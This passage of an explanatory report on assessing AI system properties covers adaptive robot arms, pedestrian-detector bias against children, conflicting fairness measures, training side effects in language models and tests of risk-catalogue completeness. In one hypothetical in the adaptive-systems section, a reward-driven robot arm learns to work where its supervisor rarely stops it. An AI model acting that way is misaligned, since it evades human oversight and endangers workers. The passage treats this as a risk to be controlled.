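All of these times have to be measured, and the measurements hold only while the system behaves as it did in the test. Some systems keep learning in use. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that they can move away from their original specification and even acquire new functions, which makes them difficult to validate. If the robot arm learned to save time by swinging heavier boxes faster, it would take longer to stop, and the two-metre limit could become too short.

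Not every adaptive system has this problem. Under the 2022 ISO/IEC draft, a system that switches between models in response to events around it also counts as adaptive. If the robot cell had one model for daylight and another for the night shift, a tester could test both models and the switch between them. With continuous learning, she can't test the later versions because they don't exist yet. Even without continuous learning, according to ISO/IEC TS 8200, nobody can determine all the possible outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so some of its states may remain unidentified, and nobody can have planned a way out of those.

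Supervisors also adapt to the system they oversee. A supervisor who has watched the arm for a year knows that it slows down before it turns, and reacts when it doesn't. If the arm learns to turn without slowing down, his experience will mislead him, and he may not have been told of the change. His interventions may also affect what the arm learns. If it is rewarded for each pallet, every stop reduces what it can earn, and it could learn to work mostly in the corner he can't see well because he stops it less often there.

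The factory can deal with much of this by not letting the arm learn while it works and by repeating the timing tests after each update. If the arm has to learn while working, a separate control that can overrule it should enforce a maximum speed and load, so that the arm still stops within 0.8 seconds. The supervisor's reaction time has no such limit, so the factory would have to keep measuring it.

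## Does fairness belong in a safety analysis?

A detector that finds 99.9% of people in ordinary clothes but only 90% of those in welding gear is mainly a danger to welders. An assessor could record this fault under robustness or under fairness. The choice matters because several of the guides treat fairness as separate from safety, so an analyst who follows them may never compare how well the detector protects different people.

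### The case for each side

Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, the Australian printing of ISO/IEC 23894, lists fairness and safety as separate objectives and names no risk source after fairness. Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* puts fairness in the ethical block, apart from the sources it links directly to safety. Poretschkin and colleagues also separate the two. Their example of unfairness is a system that helps decide on loans or job applications, and their example of a different risk is a car that overlooks a pedestrian because of image noise. Clause 8 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety, has no heading for fairness and mentions it only as something that may suffer when a system isn't transparent enough.

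The case for leaving fairness out is that functional safety, as the Bureau of Indian Standards document describes it, is about physical harm. A bank that refuses someone a loan because of her nationality wrongs her but doesn't physically injure her. A right to complain and a new decision might help her, but a fence or a stop button wouldn't. Equal treatment also doesn't make a system safe. A detector that misses half of all adults and half of all children treats both groups equally but is still dangerous.

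The case for including fairness is that unequal error rates can mean unequal danger. If a car's detector misses children more often than adults, the car is more likely to hit a child, so the unfairness is also a safety problem. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, describe a report for the European Commission that goes further. It says that deploying automated vehicles would be unethical if any group of road users faced more risk than before, even if the total risk fell.

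Suppose ordinary cars kill 90 adults and 10 children a year in some city, and automated cars would kill 35 adults and 15 children. An analyst who looks only at the total would welcome the fall from 100 deaths to 50, but the Commission's experts would object to the five additional child deaths.

Their rule is hard to apply as it stands, because anyone who divides road users finely enough will find some group that is worse off, if only by chance. Someone has to choose the groups beforehand. But the idea behind it fits the vocabulary of safety quite well. Tolerable risk depends partly on a society's values, so a society may refuse to tolerate a risk that falls mainly on children.

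### Do detectors miss children more often?

Pedestrian detectors are a good test of both arguments because their errors can kill, and researchers have measured which people they miss. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) was an early audit of these systems, chosen because they affect physical safety. It found that the detectors did clearly worse on children.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of eight detectors that researchers often use, four for general objects and four for pedestrians, on 8,311 street pictures from four datasets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult from their appearance, and a third settled disagreements. This gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. A detector counted as finding a pedestrian if its box overlapped sufficiently with the correct one. The **miss rate** is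 the share of pedestrians a detector failed to find.

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. Children had a significantly higher miss rate in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The table shows four of the detectors and the average of all eight.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
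| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

CSP has the smallest gap of the eight detectors, measured as either a difference or a ratio. An assessor who wanted the fairest detector would therefore choose CSP, although it misses almost twice as many children as Faster RCNN. For a safety analysis, each group's miss rate matters more than the gap between groups.

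The results for other groups were less clear. The miss rate was 1.19 points higher for women than for men, but the difference was not statistically significant. This gap was close to zero by day and 3.37 points at night. The average difference by skin tone was only 0.44 points, partly because the detectors disagreed. Three of the four general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, while three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly more often, though not significantly.

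A likely reason for the gap between children and adults is that children are smaller. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to take up less of the picture. If size is the reason, a car may need to be closer to detect a child than to detect an adult, which leaves it less room to brake.

The percentages don't measure how often a car would hit somebody, because they come from single pictures, while a car takes many pictures and may have other sensors, as the car in Tempe did. The study also left out people who were less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, so a child stepping out from behind a parked van may not be in it. The sample of 591 children is also small. Li and colleagues checked the effect of having far more adults than children by removing up to 80% of the adults, and the gap remained. But they used the same 591 children each time, so the check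 can't show whether those children were typical. Only 68 of them are in the dataset taken entirely at night, so the night figures for children are rough.

### What newer detectors do

Detectors have changed since then. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested five pedestrian detectors and three variants of a newer general-purpose detector, YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. They sorted the pedestrians automatically by posture, the direction they faced, and which parts of their bodies were hidden, using the positions of their joints. They didn't test age, so we can't tell from their study whether the gap for children has narrowed.

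The detectors were worse at finding people with their legs together, people with straight elbows, and people seen from the side. Side views are especially important because pedestrians crossing the road usually have their side to the car. Hiding the lower body also reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or the head. At a medium setting, Cascade R-CNN missed about 8% of all pedestrians, but its miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for people whose right knee was hidden than for those whose right knee was visible. A detector may therefore be more likely to miss a packer kneeling behind a pallet.

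Cascade R-CNN still had the lowest miss rate of the eight detectors and the smallest differences between groups, though it wasn't the newest. Its developers had trained it on several large datasets before specialising it for pedestrians, which may have helped more than a newer design would.

The study also shows that miss rates can depend heavily on a setting that a fairness score might not mention. A detector assigns a confidence score to each detection, and the user sets the minimum score for accepting it. ALFNet, another of the detectors, missed 7% of pedestrians when Khoshkdahan and colleagues accepted every detection and 61% when they required a score of at least 0.75. A supplier's miss rate is therefore of little use without the minimum score.

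### Which argument survives

A wrongly refused loan still isn't a physical injury, so an analysis limited to functional safety can leave it out, provided somebody examines it elsewhere. But that doesn't justify leaving out fairness altogether, since a missed child is both a case of unequal treatment and a safety failure.

A defender of the narrow view could point out that a good robustness test would have found the problem without mentioning fairness, but only if the tester had thought to check small people separately. The introduction to ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that training can steer a model away from rare but real cases, but it doesn't say which cases those are for a given system.

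Fairness and hazard analysis suggest different people to include in testing. Steimers and Schneider take their groups from German equal treatment law, which covers nationality, ethnic origin, gender, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity, and tell the assessor to add others where the context requires it. This list might lead a tester to think of wheelchair users and older workers, while the hazard analysis would add kneeling packers, welders and people who approach from the side. She can run the same test on all of them, and she should use both lists because each includes people the other misses.

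Steimers and Schneider suggest first asking whether a system has any information that distinguishes between individuals or groups. If it has none, they write, one can assume that its risk of discrimination isn't high. This question could be misleading for a pedestrian detector. The supplier might well answer that the system has no data on age, but people's height is visible in the images, and the detector can miss children even if nobody has labelled them as children.

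### One heading, several properties

Even with an obvious measure such as a detector's miss rate, an assessor must choose how to compare groups. The eight detectors in the study by Li and colleagues missed an average of 41.25% of children and 18.80% of adults by day, and 63.20% and 37.72% at night. The difference grows from 22 to 25 percentage points, so Li and colleagues conclude that darkness makes the bias worse. The ratio, however, falls from 2.2 to 1.7, which suggests the opposite. Both calculations are correct, and an assessor can't tell from the word "fairness" which to use.

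The choice becomes harder when a system makes decisions about people. Suppose a company uses cameras to identify workers who are too tired to work near machines, and sends them home without pay. Each shift has 1,000 workers, of whom 500 are really too tired on the night shift and 200 on the day shift. On each shift, the system catches 80% of the tired workers, and 80% of the workers it flags are really too tired.

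| | Night shift | Day shift |
|---|---|---|
| Tired workers | 500 | 200 |
| Tired workers flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Tired workers missed | 100 | 40 |
| Rested workers | 500 | 800 |
| Rested workers flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False alarm rate among rested workers | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

The manager can correctly point out that an alarm is equally reliable on both shifts, and say that the system is therefore fair. A rested night worker can reply, also correctly, that she is four times as likely as a rested day worker to lose her pay for no reason.

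Steimers and Schneider list nine measures of fairness, six for groups and three for individuals, but give no rule for choosing between them. The cameras pass some of these measures and fail others:

| Measure | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The system flags the same share of each shift | Fails, 50% and 20% |
| Equality of opportunity | It catches the same share of tired workers | Passes, 80% and 80% |
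| Predictive equality | It flags the same share of rested workers | Fails, 20% and 5% |
| Equalised odds | Both of the shares among tired and rested workers are the same | Fails |
| Fairness through unawareness | It doesn't use the shift in its decisions | Passes, if nobody gives it the shift |

The manager was satisfied because the alarms were equally reliable. This property is usually called equal predictive value and is closely related to calibration, another measure on the list. The remaining measures need further judgements. For example, fairness through awareness requires the system to treat similar people similarly, so somebody has to define "similar".

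Steimers and Schneider also give an intuitive version of equalised odds, that the system should classify the same number of people in each group as positive, but equalised odds doesn't imply this. If the system caught 80% of tired workers and wrongly flagged 5% of rested ones on both shifts, it would satisfy equalised odds, but it would flag 425 night workers and 200 day workers.

### Why the measures conflict

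A better camera might reduce the false alarms, but as long as some remain, it can't satisfy both the manager and the night worker. The reason is arithmetic. Suppose a share *p* of a group is tired, the system catches a share *c* of them, and a share *v* of its alarms is right. Then for every worker in the group there are *c* × *p* correct alarms. Since correct alarms are a share *v* of all alarms, there are *c* × *p* × (1 − *v*) / *v* false ones. Dividing by the share of rested workers, 1 − *p*, gives the false alarm rate:

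**False alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c***

For the night shift this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for the day shift it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If *c* and *v* are the same for both shifts, the false alarm rates can be equal only if *p* is also the same or there are no false alarms.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relationship while studying tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for systems that give people risk scores instead of a yes or no. If two groups have different base rates (shares of true cases), only a perfect predictor can be equally well calibrated for both groups and also give them the same average score among true cases and the same average score among everyone else.

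The company therefore has to give something up. With a more accurate system for the night shift, it could lower that shift's false alarm rate to 5% and still catch 80% of the tired workers. But 94% of night alarms would then be correct, compared with 80% of day alarms, and day workers could complain that theirs are less reliable. Or the company could keep the alarms equally reliable and reach the 5% rate by flagging fewer night workers. It would then catch only 100 of the 500 tired night workers and leave the other 400 working beside the machines.

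Even an equal catch rate doesn't protect the two shifts equally, though it seems the natural choice for safety. The system misses 20% of tired workers on both shifts, which leaves 100 tired people at work on the night shift and 40 on the day shift. To reduce the night shift's number to 40 as well, the system would have to catch 92% of its tired workers.

This conflict doesn't arise for the pedestrian detectors. The comparison includes only real pedestrians, so the base rate is 100% in every group. A false alarm, such as a post mistaken for a person, has no age or gender, and both Li and colleagues and Khoshkdahan and colleagues leave false alarms out of their fairness measures for this or a similar reason. Li and colleagues also point out that statistical parity and equality of opportunity give the same value here. An assessor who has learned about fairness from detectors may therefore not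 expect the conflict in a system that judges people.

### What the catalogue should ask for

A catalogue that lists "fairness" as a single entry lets a supplier choose whichever measure its system passes. The company could truthfully report equal catch rates as evidence that its cameras are fair, and never mention the night workers who lost their pay. The assessor should ask the supplier to record which groups it compared, which errors it counted, what setting it used, how large a gap or miss rate it accepts, and who made these choices and why.

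For the robot cell, the entry might require the detector to miss fewer than one person in a thousand in each group, including kneeling people, people in welding gear, short people and wheelchair users. It would also state the confidence setting. The factory chose a limit for each group instead of equal miss rates because equal rates could all be bad. By the earlier arithmetic, showing this takes about 3,000 independent images per group without a miss, so a longer list of groups requires more images. The factory should also record which groups it left out.

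### Privacy

Steimers and Schneider describe privacy as people's ability to control or influence what information others collect, store and disclose about them. The guides separate privacy from safety, as they do fairness, so the same test applies to privacy, namely whether a weakness in it can lead to an injury.

A privacy breach usually can't cause an accident, at least not directly. If the factory keeps the pictures from its near-miss log for ten years without a reason, it may break European data protection law even if nobody looks at them. The law limits storage to what the purpose requires. A manager who uses the log to find out who takes long breaks also does harm without causing an accident. A broader risk analysis should cover these cases, but adding them to the analysis of the robot arm wouldn't make the arm any less likely to injure someone.

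Some privacy failures do create a physical danger, for example when a violent former partner obtains the log and learns that a particular worker is alone in the hall every night at two. An attacker doesn't always need the stored files, and may be able to extract personal training data from the model itself. The safety analyst should therefore ask what someone who wanted to hurt a worker could learn from the system, and leave storage periods to whoever is responsible for data protection.

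## What happens when improving one property worsens another?

An assessor who checks a catalogue one property at a time can approve every property and still miss a risk, because a measure that strengthens one property may weaken another she has already approved. This is less of a problem with ordinary safety software. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards printing), engineers usually design the measures against different risks so that they don't interfere, and a tester can check each one separately. A trained model has no such separation, as the problem of retraining the detector showed.

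### Conflicts that ISO/IEC TR 5469 records

The first conflict is between transparency and privacy, security or confidentiality. If the supplier of the robot cell's detector published the model's parameters, an auditor could use them to search for a patch that hides its wearer from the detector, but so could an attacker. The supplier can ease this conflict by showing the parameters only to the auditor.

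Fairness can also conflict with privacy. According to *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), fairer recommendations often require more information about users, which raises the risk of leaks. Checking whether the factory's detector misses older workers more often would raise the same problem, because someone would have to record the ages of the people in the test images.

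Explainability can conflict with performance, because keeping an explanation short enough to read limits how much information the model can contain. In *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Steimers and Schneider recommend simple models that people can check and correct by hand, but warn that these are often less accurate. If the factory replaced its detector, which misses one person in a thousand, with a simpler one that misses three, then by the earlier arithmetic injuries would rise from ten a year to thirty. The simpler model would be safer only if its explanations helped an engineer remove more than two thirds of the misses.

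In two short notes, ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls the properties that protect a system from attack "contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety. It gives no example and leaves the problem to a higher-level judgement of whether the whole system is suitable.

### A stop that an attacker can trigger

The robot arm stops whenever the detector finds a person, so an outsider could halt production by projecting brief images of a person onto the floor of the cell. Each stop is fairly harmless, but together they are expensive. A security engineer therefore changes the software so that the arm stops only when the detector finds a person in four pictures in a row. With a new picture every 0.1 seconds, this adds 0.3 seconds to the reaction time.

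Before the change, a worker walking towards the arm reached it after 1.25 seconds, and detecting her and stopping the arm took 1.0 second in total. Now that takes 1.3 seconds, so the arm is still moving when she gets there.

An assessment that checks each property separately could easily approve this change. Under security, the brief images no longer stop the arm. Under robustness, the detector finds as many people in the test pictures as before. The factory also has a record of the arm passing a stopping test, but that test was done before the change.

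The remedy has to come from the whole system, as ISO/IEC suggest. If the factory slowed the arm so that it could stop in 0.5 seconds, the total would fall back to 1.0 second even with the new filter. The factory would then move fewer boxes, a loss that falls under neither security nor safety.

In the risk management process that Steimers and Schneider propose, the analyst chooses measures, examines the risks that those measures create, and then judges whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable. The filter is a security measure, so she would have to examine what else it changes.

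### Training a model on human preferences

Researchers have measured such side effects mostly in language models. Developers commonly train these with **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested whether RLHF also improves specific aspects of a model's trustworthiness.

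They took four language models with up to about seven billion parameters and a public Anthropic dataset of about 100,000 preference comparisons. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning), then applied two common RLHF algorithms separately. The table shows the average changes across all four models and both algorithms.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
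| Toxicity | Continue sentences that tend to provoke offensive text | No clear change |
| Stereotypical bias | Say whether one agrees with 1,152 stereotyped statements | 150% more bias |
| Machine ethics | Say whether 983 wrongful acts are against human morality | 31% better |
| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% less accurate |
| Privacy | Keep a secret that the user has just shared | 12% more leaks |

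The percentages are relative changes. In the ethics test, the share of wrongful acts that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to about 39%.

Toxicity hardly changed because two effects roughly cancelled out. About 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, so imitating them made the models somewhat more toxic. But 8.6% of the rejected answers were highly toxic, so learning from the comparisons reduced toxicity again. For bias and privacy, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suspect that the models learned to please the user, which can mean agreeing with a prejudice or revealing a secret on request.

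The same habit of answering yes could also explain the one clear improvement, in ethics. Yes was always the right answer in the ethics test, because all 983 acts were morally wrong, but it was the wrong answer in the bias test. A model that learned to say yes more often would look both more ethical and more biased without any change in its moral judgement. The ethics test would have needed some harmless acts to rule this out.

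### What later experiments found

Later work partly confirms the result on bias. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained its own models and found that RLHF didn't adequately reduce bias, and that supervised fine-tuning beforehand seemed to make existing biases harder to remove. In the 2024 experiment, too, most of the increase in bias came from the fine-tuning step.

Other kinds of training produce different side effects. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models that developers had trained further to reason step by step with the versions from before that training. The training methods were fine-tuning on written reasoning, reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning, and distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one. The study's results are averages with neutral instructions.

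| | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled toxicity but left stereotyping almost unchanged, while distillation did roughly the reverse. As moral judgement fell after fine-tuning, the share of questions the models refused to answer rose from 0.5% to 83%.

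Whether fine-tuning improved or worsened privacy depended on the test. When the prompt contained examples that encouraged the model to reveal personal data, fine-tuning reduced leaks from 97% to 88%. When the examples showed the model how to refuse, it raised leaks from 22% to 83%. Distillation reduced leaks in both tests. An assessor who ran only the first test would report that fine-tuning had improved privacy.

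Kini and colleagues also present a summary chart in which all six properties they tested get worse. The chart combines the safety result from distillation, the stereotyping result from reinforcement learning and the other four from fine-tuning, so it doesn't describe any one kind of model. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones.

Side effects also occur without retraining. *Steering* changes a model's internal activations while it runs to strengthen or weaken a particular behaviour. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three small models. Suppressing the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests worsened their moral judgement by up to 26%. Attempts to reduce made-up answers shifted their political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

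The widest comparison, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), scored 121 language models on nine properties. Models that were better at resisting **jailbreaks**, prompts meant to trick them into harmful answers, tended to refuse harmless requests more often. The correlation between the two scores was −0.39, so one accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. Privacy had little connection with most other properties. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than GPT-4o but 21.7 points lower on privacy. In five of the seven model families examined, the newer model lost more than two points on privacy.

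These comparisons are between finished products that differ in many ways, so they can't show what caused a change. The experiments with matched models are better evidence of cause, but they used small models. Together, the studies suggest that side effects are common and hard to predict. Ethics improved in the 2024 experiment but got worse in all three columns of the 2026 one, so the 2024 result isn't a general rule about which properties improve.

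### Three ways to combine the results

Once an assessor has scores for several properties, she has to reach one decision. The simplest way is a **weighted total**. In this invented comparison, two robot cells have scores out of 100:

| Property | Weight | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 30% | 90 | 75 |
| Security | 20% | 90 | 75 |
| Transparency | 15% | 95 | 75 |
| Auditability | 15% | 95 | 75 |
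| Controllability | 20% | 30 | 75 |
| **Total** | | **79.5** | **75** |

Cell A has the highest score, although its stop button often responds too late. If the button didn't work at all, and A therefore scored zero for controllability, A would still have 73.5 points, almost as many as B. The scoring lets good documents make up for a broken stop button, which they can't do in the factory.

The result also depends on the weights. If controllability counted for 28% instead of 20%, with the other weights reduced in proportion, B would win. When Deniz and colleagues ranked real models with weights suited to different users, such as a hospital or a programming assistant, 27% of the pairs among the top 15 models changed order. GPT-4o moved 13 places between its best and worst rankings. Random weights mostly preserved the broad groups of stronger and weaker models, so a total score may be good enough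 for a first shortlist.

Real total scores can also hide weaknesses. GPT-4o had the seventh-highest total (78.0) and the best privacy score of any model, but it scored only 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that any metric reduces information and can therefore obscure safety issues. It recommends using several metrics, including one for the errors that matter to safety.

A **minimum level** for each property prevents this kind of compensation. With a minimum of 60, cell A fails, however good its documents are. But minimum levels don't solve everything:

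- They have to apply to the same version of the system. The filter against projected images could pass its security minimum this month while the stopping test on file dates from last month.
- They don't register losses above the limit. A model whose privacy score fell from 91 to 69 would still pass a minimum of 60, and nobody would have to explain why.
- No system may be able to meet them all at once, as with some combinations of fairness measures.

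The assessor can also require a separate argument for each trade-off. The factory would write that the filter reduces false stops but adds 0.3 seconds, that a slower arm makes up for the delay, and that the final version stopped in time in new tests. Another engineer could challenge any of these claims, which she can't easily do with a total of 79.5. Steimers and Schneider define acceptable risk at the start of their process, which also helps because a limit already in writing is harder to relax to fit a measure.

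This takes more work, and it depends on someone noticing the trade-off. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and few organisations will argue about every pair after each update. Repeating all the tests after a change would show which pairs need an argument, though only for effects the tests can measure. A sensible order is to reject anything below a minimum, then argue about the remaining trade-offs, and use totals only to decide which products to examine.

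### Will the conflicts last?

Many of these conflicts may come from current techniques. ISO/IEC TR 5469 attributes the drawbacks of explainability to the limits of current technology. According to *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), developers can improve both trustworthiness and usefulness by adjusting the training as it proceeds.

The scores from Deniz and colleagues partly support this. Between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.5, the score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 70.5 to 98.5, and the score for answering harmless requests rose from 67.2 to 82.3. The newer model lost only about two points each on privacy and on refusing openly harmful requests. Grok 4 scored higher than Grok 3 both overall and on privacy, so a model can improve overall without getting worse on privacy.

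A small comparison in *MASteer* (2025) is less clear, because the steering method that preserved general knowledge also improved safety less. One method raised a Llama model's safety score from 43.9 to 48.8 but lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 57.2 to 51.9. Another kept the general knowledge score at 57.8 but raised safety only to 46.7.

An assessor has to judge the system as it is now, so a conflict between two properties matters even if engineers may solve it in two years. But if she knows that the conflict comes from the technique used, she can ask the supplier for a better technique before she accepts a loss in either property.

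Some conflicts will probably remain. If any bystander can stop the robot arm, so can a saboteur, and no system can reliably tell them apart in the second before an accident. Similarly, lowering the detector's minimum confidence score makes it miss fewer people but stop the arm more often for coats and shadows. A better detector would make fewer errors of both kinds, but someone would still have to choose the minimum score.

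## How can the completeness of a catalogue be tested?

An assessor can weigh only the properties on her list, and no way of combining their scores will account for a missing property. Anyone who relies on a catalogue therefore needs to know how complete it is, and for what purpose.

### Complete for what?

Someone who calls a catalogue complete may be making any of three claims:

- **Requirements:** the list covers the quality requirements that people state for AI systems.
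- **Known risk factors:** the list covers the risk factors that researchers, regulators and accident investigators have described so far.
- **Hazards of one system:** an analyst who works through the list will find every hazard of a particular system, such as the robot cell.

ISO/IEC limit their claims for ISO/IEC 25059 to requirements, and the scope clause in CEN's *Software engineering* covers only checking requirements against the list. Testing the list itself would mean checking it against requirements. A researcher could collect the requirements that a few hundred buyers have written for AI systems, try to sort each one under a heading in the list, and count those that fit under none.

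Comparing a catalogue with other catalogues, accident reports and incident databases can provide evidence that it covers the known risk factors. A claim that it covers them all needs a date, because a catalogue that covered every risk factor known in 2022 may have gaps now.

The claim that a catalogue covers every hazard is much harder to support, because its headings don't identify specific hazards. "Reliability" covers an overloaded processor that delays the stop command, but the analyst still has to think of that case. Nothing can prove the claim, though an accident can disprove it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, argues that nobody can verify before deployment whether an analysis has identified every failure that could lead to harm. New kinds of failure appear only in incidents, often years after the designers made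 their decisions. Even then, outsiders may not learn of them, because companies tend to keep their incident databases closed for fear of liability.

### Comparing a list with other lists

The easiest test is to look for entries in other lists that the catalogue lacks. Steimers and Schneider did this in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*. They went through a survey of measures for making AI safe, identified the problem each measure addresses, and checked whether their own list contained it. They then checked the list against requirements from the draft EU AI Act, the EU expert group and ISO/IEC, including the current work of the ISO/IEC working group on trustworthiness. After these steps they considered their technical sources of risk complete, but when they applied the list to real accidents, they found that a critical source was missing.

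The successful comparisons had proved little, as one would expect when the authors of such lists borrow from one another.

Lists can also differ because their authors had different purposes. *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a blog post by Leone de Castris from the Alan Turing Institute, compares two ISO/IEC standards, NIST's framework and a Chinese government framework. He explains why it matters whether risk means harm to people or an effect on an organisation's objectives, using the example of a technically sound and profitable system that causes psychological harm, such as addiction, to some of its users. A company that counts only threats to its own objectives could leave this harm off its list and still call the list complete by its own definition. Leone de Castris merges the frameworks into a single table of risk sources and hazards, which he describes as tentative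 and non-exhaustive.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the largest comparison of this kind. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "unequal performance across groups" and "overreliance and unsafe use". No document covers all 24 subdomains. The average is 8, and the range is 1 to 20. In the 2024 edition, the average was 34% of 23 subdomains, also about eight, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Newer documents don't seem to have raised the average.

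The average understates coverage somewhat, because the researchers put each risk in only one subdomain even if it fitted several. A document that warns of AI-generated disinformation gets credit under misinformation or misuse, but not both. Some documents also deal only with language models, so they shouldn't be expected to cover everything. On the other hand, a document gets credit for a subdomain even if it only briefly mentions a single matching risk.

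### Is the yardstick complete?

A comparison with the MIT taxonomy is only as good as the taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues started from an existing taxonomy of risks from language models, sorted entries from their database into it, and changed the headings until all the relevant entries fitted. This method ensures that the taxonomy fits its own database, so the fit can't count as a test of the taxonomy.

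Later additions to the database provide a better test, because the researchers had not seen them when they drew up the headings. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, from August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents. The database has since more than doubled in size, but the taxonomy has gained only one subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. This is fairly good evidence that the headings cover most of what people publish about AI risk in general.

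The fit between the repository's entries and the MIT taxonomy is weaker evidence about the risks themselves, because many of the documents repeat one another. The researchers count 20 narrative reviews of existing literature and seven systematic reviews among them. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* is the fourteenth framework in the repository, so checking its eight sources against the MIT taxonomy would partly be checking them against themselves. Some headings are also so broad that almost anything fits. A detector's failure to spot a kneeling packer would come under "lack of capability or robustness", along with nearly every other malfunction. The researchers also left about 13% of the entries unsorted, because those entries lacked detail or didn't meet the definition of a risk.

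Slattery and colleagues also tested their search for documents, and an analyst could test a search for hazards the same way. They chose four key papers that a good search should find, and used software that ranks papers by likely relevance. When they would otherwise have stopped, they had found only three of the four, and the software had ranked the fourth several thousand papers further down. They blamed a bug, switched to a different ranking model, and found the missing paper among its first two results. They would not have noticed the problem without the known papers.

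The search missed some eligible documents, even though it included reference lists and a round of expert advice. Experts later suggested 31 documents that met the criteria, and at least seven of these date from 2023 or earlier, before the April 2024 search. The search therefore found at most 86% of the eligible documents (43 of 50).

The researchers also excluded lists for a single sector and documents in languages other than English. A list of hazards for factory robots would not meet their criteria, so the taxonomy can't show whether a catalogue covers the falling box or the stopping distance. Lists from different institutions can also share gaps. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that AGORA, a collection of AI laws and other governance documents, gives the least coverage to the welfare of AI systems and to risks from several AI systems interacting. Both topics are also among the rarest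 in the 74 frameworks.

### Testing a list against accidents

An accident can reveal a risk factor that is missing from every list. After their comparison, Steimers and Schneider applied their list to several fatal accidents of recent years. They asked whether a risk assessment based on the list would have had to address the technical faults that investigators later found. The list passed in most respects, but some of the accidents involved hardware weaknesses, which they then added to it.

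A few accidents could thus reveal a gap that several comparisons had missed. The press reports that Steimers and Schneider cite for the accidents cover a 2021 Tesla crash and the Uber crash in Tempe, so the test is more informative about cars than about credit systems or factory robots.

The Tempe crash also shows how much the test's result depends on who applies it. The table pairs faults that the US investigators described with the closest heading in the finished list of eight.

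| Fault | Closest heading | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk | Complexity of the task and environment | Good |
| The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when her classification changed | Complexity of the task and environment | Loose, since this was a programming decision |
| The software delayed braking for a second without warning the operator | Degree of automation and control | Good |
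| Uber rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road | Degree of automation and control | Partial, since the fault lay in the company's supervision |
| Uber's risk assessment was inadequate | None | None |

The list covers two of the five faults if assessed strictly and four if assessed generously. Steimers and Schneider deliberately limited their list to technical sources, so the last row isn't an error on their part. But it is a gap for anyone who wants to know whether the list covers the known causes of such crashes.

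Anyone who fills in such a table already knows what went wrong, which makes it easy to find a suitable heading. A fairer test would give analysts the list and a description of the car before the crash, and ask them what could go wrong. This would show whether the list helps people find the fault, not just whether the fault fits under one of its headings. The factory could do the same with an older robot cell whose accident records it has kept. If analysts who haven't seen the records foresee 12 of the 20 recorded accidents and near misses, the factory has a rough measure of how much they overlook.

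### Counting the incidents that don't fit

A few accidents can expose a gap in a catalogue, but they can't show how large the gaps are. To measure that, someone has to sort many incidents under the catalogue's properties and count those that fit none of them.

The MIT AI Risk Repository describes two taxonomies based on real incidents, one from 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI and the other from 135 incidents with chatbots. Another page of the repository mentions an incident tracker whose makers map incidents to the MIT taxonomy.

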